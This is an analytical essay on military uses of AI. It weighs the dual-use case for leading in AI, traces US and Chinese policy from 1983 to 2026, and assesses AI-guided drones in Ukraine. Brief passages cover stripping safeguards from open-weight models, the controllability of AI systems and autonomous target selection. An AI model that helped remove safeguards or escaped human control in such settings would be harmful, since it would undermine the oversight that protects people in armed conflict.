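# Military uses of AI and the dual-use argument for leading in AI development

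## The dual-use argument and the five claims it depends on

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, steer drones, propose targets, plan operations and find weaknesses in an opponent's computers. Companies wrote much of the underlying software for civilian customers. Governments and companies often cite this overlap when they argue that their country must lead in AI and develop it quickly. In this dual-use argument, they reason that AI also decides military strength, so a country that falls behind in the technology will fall behind in war.

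The *Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan US panel of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, contains a well-known statement of the argument. It calls AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" because a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster than a person gives its owner an edge in any field, civilian or military. The commission called for armed forces ready for AI by 2025, $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research, a lead of at least two generations over China in advanced chips, and stronger export controls. Many of these measures reach well beyond the Pentagon, and it is not obvious that a claim about the nature of the technology justifies such a broad set of policies.

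### The terms

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A farmer can fly a small commercial drone over a field to photograph crops, and a soldier can fly the same machine over a trench. NSCAI's chair and vice chair warned that pairing such a drone with AI software makes it a "smart weapon". In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) points out that national security needs and federal money drove other military technologies, whereas commercial industry funds most AI, for civilian purposes. The dual-use argument spreads easily into civilian policy because, if the army gets its AI from the market, anything that slows the market can look like a defence problem.

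A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could look for the same bugs to exploit them. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released several. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

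The usual reference for autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's directive. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. A drone that circles an area and dives on any radar transmitter it detects would qualify, even if a person could call it off. A drone with terminal guidance, where the operator picks out a tank on a screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, would not qualify because a person chose the target. People often describe this difference as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and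 "on the loop" to its supervised autonomous weapons. US policy does not require a human in the loop. The belief that it does is a common mistake, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, has to correct it even among Pentagon officials.

A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. It might combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio traffic to give an officer a list of places where missile launchers are probably hidden. Such systems support the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. For a missile launcher, a satellite spots a suspicious vehicle, an analyst confirms what it is, an officer weighs the choice of weapon and the danger to nearby civilians, an aircraft strikes, and a later image shows whether the launcher was destroyed. AI can help with one of these steps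 without being any use for the next.

Military AI covers very different kinds of software. A weapon can meet the definition of autonomous without using a frontier model, and a decision-support system may depend more on well-kept databases than on any model.

### Five claims

To get from "AI has military uses" to "our country must lead in AI and hurry", a speaker has to establish five things:

1. Value: AI gives armed forces a large advantage.
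2. Transfer: leading in general AI development produces that advantage.
3. Rivalry: a rival will gain it if we do not.
4. Durability: a lead lasts long enough to matter.
5. Cost: what a country gives up for speed harms its security less than the lead helps it.

The conclusion requires all five claims to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all hold would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the claims are matters of degree and partly depend on each other. For instance, an AI that rapidly improved itself would raise both value and durability. The calculation is still a reason to be cautious about an argument whose steps each merely sound plausible.

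Supporters differ enormously in how much military value they claim for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines a data center that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and 10 million to weapons research. He suggests that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier predicted a "decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. Both are forecasts about systems that the writers expect, so the record of today's drones can neither confirm nor refute them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* that AI is a general-purpose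 technology like electricity, and that nobody talks about an electricity arms race. NSCAI had also considered electricity and thought even that comparison inadequate. If Horowitz is right, AI could transform every army without giving an advantage to the country that developed it first.

Transfer is the claim that speakers most often leave unstated. The White House did state it in the opening lines of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which promise that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits" (annotated in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy*, 2025). Chhabra (2025) argued in testimony to the US Senate that the same frontier models will power scientific discovery, advanced manufacturing and military cyber operations, so a lead in the models becomes a lead in all three. Anthropic says that when a model acquires a new ability in targeting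 or in coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls the model can field that ability in "weeks, not years". Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a higher benchmark score does not produce drones. Someone has to find the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the war, and the country with the best model may not be the best at any of this.

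The claim about rivalry is usually about China. US President Donald Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on social media in September 2026, and *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making much the same point in June. The first part of the claim is that China wants military AI and can build it. This is hard to dispute, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, already buys AI from Chinese companies, and Anthropic counts China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories working near the frontier.

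The other half of the rivalry claim is that American restraint would not slow China down, and the evidence for this is less clear. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports an analysis in which China's advances depend closely on the pace of American progress, so that US regulation would slow both countries. Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, says Chinese laboratories are close behind partly because of large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. A laboratory that learns from American models learns less when those models improve more slowly. Anthropic concludes that the United States should block the copying. That may well be right, but the claim "if we do not, they will" is less certain whether or not it is.

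Those who expect an AI lead to last argue that better AI helps to build better AI. In Thiessen (2026), *The AI danger that matters most?*, Christian Brose, president of the arms maker Anduril, argues that a country that trailed in missiles during the Cold War could build more, whereas a country that trails in self-improving AI may never catch up. NSCAI's commissioners likewise expected "significant first-mover advantages". Yet the commission's chair and vice chair also described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", which does not suggest a lasting monopoly. Both statements can be true if the first concerns, say, the most expensive models and the second concerns the software in a cheap drone. Paul Scharre doubts that such a lead is available in drones and AI together. According to CNAS's (2026) summary of Scharre's article in *Foreign Affairs*, the United States will not enjoy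 the advantage that it once held in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons.

How long a lead in AI development must be to give a military advantage depends on how fast armed forces adopt new models. Let L be the number of months by which a country's best models lead, *a* the months its own forces need to put a new model to use, and *b* the months the rival's forces need. The lead in the field is then L + *b* − *a*. If a country has a three-month lead but its forces need six months longer than the rival's, its lead in the field is minus three months, and it goes to war with the older model. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warns that a three-month gap between models can vanish if the other side is better at turning AI into operations. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, and argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation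 might stretch it to between 12 and 24 months. The longer lead could survive a military delay that might erase the shorter one.

The cost claim is stated most plainly in a January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its makers and users intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. The memorandum calls for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release and lets a board waive requirements that no statute imposes. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth lists testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks". But testing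 is also how an army finds out that a weapon does not work, so cutting it can reduce the military strength that moving faster was meant to increase. Critics of the cost claim can value security as much as Hegseth does and still argue that speed adds too little to it.

### A modest version and a strong version

People who disagree about the dual-use argument are often defending different conclusions under that name. The modest version is that armed forces need good AI and defences against other people's. It requires little more than the Value claim and the safe assumption that some adversary will also have AI. Countries can act on it by buying, testing and training, without leading the world in AI, which most never will. Bauschard, a critic of the race, readily accepts this version, agreeing that if China develops better drones, the United States needs drones and defences that can counter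 them.

The strong version holds that the country must lead in every area of AI and must loosen constraints to do so. It requires all five claims to be true. Official documents tend to merge the two versions. *America's AI Action Plan* lists the adoption of AI by the Department of Defense a few lines from "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", as though a reason for one were a reason for the other.

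One can even accept one part of the strong version and reject the other. Amodei makes about as strong a case for leading as anyone, yet wants binding rules at home. He would require qualified third parties to test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would give the government power to block a release. In September 2026 he went further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies slow the improvement of their models without giving up the American lead. One may think this combination unworkable, but it shows that "we must lead" does not entail "we must deregulate".

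Evidence for the modest version is nevertheless often used to support the strong one. Anthropic argues that democracies need a commanding lead in frontier models, partly because the PLA has deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is evidence that commercial models transfer to military use in China, and any army that may face such swarms should prepare for them. But Anthropic also judges that Chinese models trail the American frontier. If a model behind the frontier can coordinate a swarm, then swarms don't prove that an army needs a frontier model. Nor does the example show whether a better model would have made the swarm more dangerous, by how much, or for how long.

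Brose's public remarks show the same gap between evidence and conclusion. Stassis (2026) reported in *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* that Brose's lesson from recent war, as of June 2026, was that the United States needs large numbers of cheaper weapons. By September he was saying that the country "cannot slow down" in AI. Both may be sound advice, but meeting the need for cheap weapons depends mainly on factories and procurement. One could fully accept that need and still think that frontier laboratories should take more time.

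### Questions to ask of any statement

In practice, versions of the dual-use argument differ in four ways. Speakers may use "AI" to mean a frontier model, an open-weight model, or a small program on board a drone. They may be comparing it with no AI, last year's model, or whatever the rival has. They may also have different military tasks in mind and want different policies.

Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China were to "pull away from us on AI" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Bessent added that even the huge American defence budget would not protect the country, according to 凤凰网's *美财长急了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. In these remarks, Bessent did not specify which AI or which military task was meant, or how far ahead China would be. The policy at issue is easier to identify, because the same Chinese report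 says Bessent criticised local resistance to large data centers. Pennsylvania, for example, now requires developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy affordability and environmental protection, and to win local approval first. To determine whether that rule endangers the United States, one would have to ask how much computing power the country would lose because of it, what the armed forces would have done with that computing power, and whether China would have gained as a result.

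## How governments have used the argument since 1983

An official text that uses the dual-use argument is easier to judge once the reader has identified the threat its writers name, the military use they promise and the policy they ask for. The reader can then ask whether the writers would still want the policy if the threat did not exist. If they would, the threat may do more to win support for the policy than to justify it. The policy may still be good, but it needs a different justification.

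Governments have written texts of this kind for more than forty years. One of the earliest is among the most instructive because historians have read its drafts and investigated what the money bought.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, proposed to create machines that could see, understand speech, reason and plan, by advancing chips, computer design and AI software together. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) puts the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, although a later chapter gives $500 million. DARPA promised a return in both "national security and economic strength".

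The planners described the threat as "massed forces" and named no enemy state. American forces would need smarter machines to hold off an opponent with greater numbers. The planners argued that existing computers were too rigid for this and gave an example from a recent war. One side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to write a fix and get it to the front.

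DARPA chose three military applications. The first was an autonomous land vehicle that might scout up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, avoid obstacles and report what it found. The planners thought that its navigation would need an expert system, which is a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The system would need about 6,500 rules and run 7,000 rules a second, while expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. The second application, the pilot's associate, would take spoken commands in a fighter's cockpit, monitor the aircraft for faults and help with tactics. The third, a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts, would display the battle area, estimate the enemy's intentions, propose courses of action, simulate how each would turn out, and draft the plan for whichever one the commander chose.

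In 1983, DARPA expected the promised economic benefits to come from spin-offs, with dual-use technology flowing mainly from the armed forces to the market. Its planners wrote that military needs were "far more demanding of the technology" than civilian ones, so military projects would advance the research and industry would turn the results into products.

Earlier drafts of the plan had named other threats, as Roland and Shiman (2002) show in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. In September 1982 Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, justified the programme by competition with Japan, whose government had recently unveiled its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI. Kahn warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".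 By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan in the draft, and by October the planners wrote only of massed forces. The core of the request throughout was money for microelectronics, computer architecture and AI.

The promised military uses changed as well. Kahn's first draft left most of them for later because he thought nobody could predict what basic research would make possible. He compared asking for a list to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe the country before they set out. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had sounded out members of Congress and knew they wanted something concrete. The May draft therefore included an underwater vehicle. In October a land vehicle replaced it, leaving one application for each of the three services.

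None of this proves that the fear of Japan was insincere. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was alarmed enough to write to the heads of American computer companies. Cooper, according to Roland and Shiman, did not think the Fifth Generation was a major threat to the United States, but it gave DARPA a powerful argument for new money. Strategic Computing does badly on the test of crossing out the threat, because it dropped Japan from its case and still asked for the money.

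By the time the programme ended in June 1993, DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on it without producing machine intelligence. Battle management was the most successful of the three applications and gave the Navy two expert systems for planning and analysis. Computer vision improved too slowly for the land vehicle to meet its goals, and DARPA cancelled it, though work on a research vehicle continued at Carnegie Mellon University.

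The pilot's associate came closer to success. According to the Good Science Project's history of the program, Lockheed and McDonnell each paid half of their own development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter. In March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action in a simulated flight. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, which was roughly on schedule because the planners were counting on faster computers. The project still ended around 1991 without a finished system.

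Some of the best results were not on the original list. DARPA later added a logistics program called DART, which by some accounts was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the programme's spending on AI. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. The programme also helped make massively parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, practical to use.

Historians disagree about whether the programme was worth $1 billion. Roland and Shiman think that DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme. Salisbury (2020) is harsher, arguing in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that the programme failed even though some useful results were salvaged from it. Both judgments seem fair, but they address different questions. A taxpayer might be content with speech recognition and DART, but a general who had planned around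 having a robot scout in the early 1990s would not have been.

The race with Japan ended well for the United States, whose lead in AI grew over the decade. Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, since several other programmes and companies contributed. Even some of DARPA's supporters thought that Japan had chosen the wrong approach before the United States responded. Japan, the rival Kahn described in 1982, was weaker than it looked. This is easy to say in hindsight, but it is a reason to ask how anyone can know whether a rival's announced plan will work.

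The US government did not always accept the argument. Around 1990 DARPA's director, Craig Fields, invested defence money in advanced display screens and in an American company that was then courting Japanese investors. Competitors complained, and the White House of President George H. W. Bush, which did not want the government to pick winners in industry, removed him. Roland and Shiman repeat a remark attributed to the president's economic adviser Michael Boskin: "potato chips, semiconductor chips, what is the difference?" On that view, a technology's military value does not justify state support for the industry that makes it.

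### The Third Offset and China's 2017 plan

Strategic Computing followed an older American practice of using technology to counter larger forces. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and on stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. In November 2014 Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced a search for a third "offset". This time the Pentagon named the threat, saying that Russia and China had spent years modernising their forces and were reducing the American advantage.

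Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, led the effort and put AI and autonomy at its centre. He wanted software that could respond to cyberattacks and missiles faster than people can, tools to help commanders decide, and unmanned machines that fight alongside crewed ones. Most of the policy concerned the Pentagon's own research, war games and buying. The Pentagon also opened an office in Silicon Valley because, as Hagel admitted, it no longer controlled the most advanced technology.

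The Third Offset passes the crossing-out test better than Strategic Computing does, because without Russia and China there would have been little to offset. It also stayed close to the modest version of the dual-use argument, since Work asked the armed forces to use AI well, not the whole country to change its rules for developing it.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and observed that the major developed countries were already making it a national strategy, but did not single out the United States as the threat. It set goals for China to keep pace with the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

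Much of the plan concerns factories, hospitals, schools and cities. The military passages call for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, and for civilian and military researchers to share results under a policy known as military-civil fusion. Analysts can make the document look like either a war plan or an industrial policy by quoting it selectively. The plan makes the same kind of dual-use argument as DARPA did, but gives more space to the economy.

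Chinese military doctrine makes the case for AI more directly. It describes modern war as moving from a mechanised stage to an "informatized" one, centred on networks and sensors, and then to an "intelligentized" one, centred on AI. At the Communist Party's congress in October 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as being on the horizon and accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries. These texts are good evidence of what China's leaders want but much weaker evidence of what the PLA can do, just as the 1983 plan would have been a poor guide to the American army of 1993.

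### The commission's answer in 2021

Robert Work was also vice chair of the NSCAI, whose final report expanded the Third Offset's concern with military technology into a programme for the whole country. In their opening letter, Work and the chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. Washington was now using China's goals for 2030 to argue for moving quickly, much as Beijing had used the strategies of developed countries to make its own case in 2017.

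Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They also wanted perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, a new academy to train digital experts for government, and a White House council on technology. Anticipating objections like Boskin's, they wrote that this was "not a time for abstract criticism of industrial policy".

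Without the references to China, some of the letter's proposals are still well supported and others are weaker. Better-trained officials and more public research would be useful to a country with no rival, and the letter defends research partly by its benefits to medicine and science. The case for chip factories depends more on the threat from China. Most of the world's best chips came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China, and a blockade could cut off the supply to both civilian and military customers. This is one of the more persuasive dual-use arguments in these documents, because the danger is specific and the remedy addresses it. However, it supports securing the supply of chips, which a country could do without leading in AI models.

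### From the Action Plan to "speed wins"

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed policies that reached further into civilian life. It called for faster permits for data centers and for federal agencies to keep AI funding away from states with AI rules it considered burdensome. It presented China as a rival in markets, export controls and international standard-setting. Its proposals for military use were fairly general, calling for the Pentagon to find tasks to automate, train its people and secure priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

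In a passage that speakers seldom quote, the same plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. It recommends research to make models easier to interpret and control.

Secretary Hegseth made a different argument six months later in the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum issued in January 2026. He told the Department of War that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". Speed wins a race if the first to field a system gains something that the second cannot quickly copy, and if a system fielded early works well enough to be worth having. Hegseth argued for neither condition. Shortly afterwards, he wrote that the department "must accept" that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

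The strategy refers to "adversaries" without naming a rival state, and Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads them in military use of AI. He gave the department seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One, called Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is a common name for the targeting cycle). A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

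Two of Hegseth's orders concern the companies that supply the models. The first is the 30-day deadline for fielding new models, which in the formula given earlier would cut *a*, the forces' own delay, to about one month. Hegseth made the deadline a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wanted longer to adapt or test a model for military work could lose business by saying so. (Whether the forces have kept to the schedule is a matter for the later section on adoption.)

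The other order requires contracts for AI services to include the words "any lawful use" within 180 days. Hegseth wanted models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A reasonable argument for this is that in a democracy, legislatures and courts should set the limits on armed force, and a software supplier has no mandate to do so. But the law may set few limits on a new technology, and in that case "any lawful use" removes one of the few other restraints without replacing it.

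Most of the January strategy covers how the Pentagon should buy and use AI, despite its language about dominance. Someone who accepts only the modest version of the dual-use argument could agree with a good part of it, including sharing data between services and training staff.

### NSPM-11: speed and assurance

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a change from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

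Much of the text supports that description. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He told agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", and gave them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that those staff no longer have weaker models than the public. Like Hegseth, he named no rival country, and the memorandum describes competitors as states that use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

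The memorandum also imposes duties that are in tension with the January strategy. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump's definition of robustness includes performing outside the intended operating conditions, where the radar in DARPA's example failed. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must test and evaluate their systems, prioritise research on these properties, and plan a test range for national security uses. They also had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review.

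The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), wrote that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The testing provisions are more demanding than that phrase suggests, since they assign tasks to named officials with deadlines. Their weakness is that the new testing methods were due on the same day in early October as the new buying procedures, and the memorandum does not require the testing methods to be ready first. An agency that received a new model in July could follow the instruction to avoid delay long before it had a standard way to test the model.

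Trump also did not say how to choose when speed and assurance conflict. Hegseth had already chosen speed, but the White House told him to align his department's policies with the president's memorandum, so an official who wants more time for testing can now cite it.

Assurance in NSPM-11 also means protection against the supplier. Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which a mission depends without the government's knowledge and approval. A Chinese commentary on the memorandum from Fudan University cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The clause guards against a real danger, since a commander cannot base plans on software that someone else may switch off. But it could also delay repairs if a company that finds a fault has to wait for approval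 before changing the model.

### What stayed the same and what changed

Officials have kept making the same promises. Agent Network is recognisably a descendant of DARPA's battle management system, with commercial AI agents in place of 20,000 hand-written rules. Warnings that time is short have also recurred. DARPA's planners wanted to "seize the moment" in 1983, and Schmidt and Work warned in 2021 that America's room for manoeuvre was shrinking. The warning could still be true, since a technology that disappointed in 1993 may well deliver in 2026, but it has been repeated so often that urgency alone is little evidence for it.

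The rival has changed repeatedly, from Japan to the Soviet Union, then to Russia and China, then to China above all. The two American military texts of 2026 name no rival, although American officials usually mean China when they speak in public. The omission may be only diplomacy, but it makes the rivalry claim harder to check, because an analyst can compare American models, chips and drones with Chinese ones but has no way to measure a lead over "any and all adversaries".

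The largest change is in who leads the research. When Cooper toured the computer industry in the early 1980s, he found companies reluctant to invest in his kind of project and concluded that DARPA would have to push them. Hegseth wrote of a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and of drawing on hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. The shift had begun by 1979. Commercial chips had already overtaken military ones, and a Westinghouse executive said that no American weapon had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games. But in 1983 DARPA could still set the direction of AI research because it funded so much of it.

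This reversal changes the claim about transfer. DARPA designed its programme around a vehicle, a cockpit and a carrier group, so any success would have been military from the start. In 2026, the Pentagon has to find military uses for models that companies built for other customers, on terms those companies may resist. That is why so much of the January strategy and NSPM-11 concerns contracts, access and deadlines.

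Officials also now measure success differently from DARPA's planners. The planners committed to building a vehicle that could drive at 60 km/h and recognise what it saw, and it was clear in 1993 that they had not built it. Hegseth ordered his staff to track how fast they deploy AI and how much people use it, along with a less clearly defined "mission impact". Speed and use are easy to count, but an armed force could score well on both without fighting any better.

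## Measuring what AI adds to drones and autonomous weapons

Attack drones are a good place to start measuring the military value of AI, because a drone either hits its target or misses, and Ukraine and Russia each build millions of drones a year, some with AI on board and many without. Comparing the two kinds is still difficult, partly because many of the people who supply the figures also sell the drones.

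### How an attack drone works

The most common attack drone in the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small machine with four propellers, a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the camera feed from a distance and steers by radio. Without AI, the pilot navigates, spots a target, decides to attack it and flies the drone into it.

Remotely piloted drones can fail in several ways. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They described video that arrives two or three seconds late, hills that block the signal and vehicles that turn at the wrong moment. The biggest problem is jamming, which drowns out the pilot's signal with radio noise. Russian units put portable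 jammers around valuable equipment to block signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the drone just before it hits. Larger jammers cover whole stretches of the front. Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

Terminal guidance lets a drone keep flying to its target after a jammer near the target cuts the radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells such drones. A pilot flew towards an old car moving along a dirt road, selected it on the screen and let go of the control stick after a red flash showed that the software had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car. The software takes over for about the last 500 metres and uses machine vision, which recognises objects in a camera's picture. According to CSIS, one algorithm in the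 company's module tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network (a program that learns from examples) keeps redrawing the target's outline.

The person still has to find the target, choose to attack it, and get the drone close enough to lock on. Some systems also help with the approach. The widely used VGI-9 has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area until the pilot regains the link.

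Jammers also block satellite navigation, which matters more to drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Some of these drones find their position with an onboard computer that compares the view below with stored satellite images and maps. People still do much of the planning. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that each mission had a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages and that the final approach was mostly manual. Ukraine's defence ministry has since said that AI helps its "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines behind the front, both to navigate and to find targets at the end of the flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

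Software that finds targets is trained on pictures of tanks, trucks and guns, and marks similar objects in the drone's view. A pilot can then decide what to attack or let the software decide, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon. Russia may already have used such weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian expert who saw Russian forces use a group of six drones in May 2025. The drones reportedly found, classified and selected targets without an operator approving the final strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six.

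A group of drones is a swarm if its members exchange information and divide up the work. One might strike a radar while another waits to see whether a second hit is needed. A person would set the task and the area but would not fly any of the drones. CSIS found that Ukraine had tried this only in small experiments. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the general state of the technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning that software handles tracking or the final approach and a person handles the rest. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, likewise concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

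### Hit rates, and who measured them

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reports that drones without autonomous navigation hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time, and drones with it about 70 to 80%. CSIS does not sell drones, and interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. But some of those interviewees sell the software, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a trial in which the same pilots attack similar targets with and without it. Pilots might save their better drones for clear days and easy targets. The count might also leave out drones that crashed before locking on to a target.

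CSIS says the software makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but the reported rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is a factor of between 3.5 and 8. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50% of the time without AI, so the software would roughly double their hit rate. Novices gain the most, and they can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. For an army short of trained pilots, the short training time may matter as much as the improved accuracy.

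Other users were less impressed. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing machine vision told an interviewer in May 2025 that it was still "raw" and that its performance on front-line drones was mediocre. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the same manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble homing in on moving targets. This deserves some weight, because a seller has little reason to criticise the product. A pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press also called AI targeting "raw" and said that it had trouble with vehicles on uneven ground. The Fourth Law's drone did follow a moving car in 2026, but an employee was driving the car at a test site the company had chosen.

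Russian drones have had similar trouble. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a newer drone with terminal guidance. They say it can strike on its own once an operator has picked the target, but they have an interest in promoting their own product.

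The technology has probably improved since then. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) recalls a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025, disillusioned by jamming. Axe argues that terminal guidance largely solved that problem in the following months. His claim is consistent with the spread of the software, but it is a reporter's judgment rather than a new measurement of hit rates.

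Ukraine's official totals are not enough to measure what AI adds to drones. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reports 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video. Calculating a hit rate would also require the number of drones that missed, and measuring AI's effect would require separate totals for drones with and without it.

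### How many drones carry the software

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale as of June 2025.

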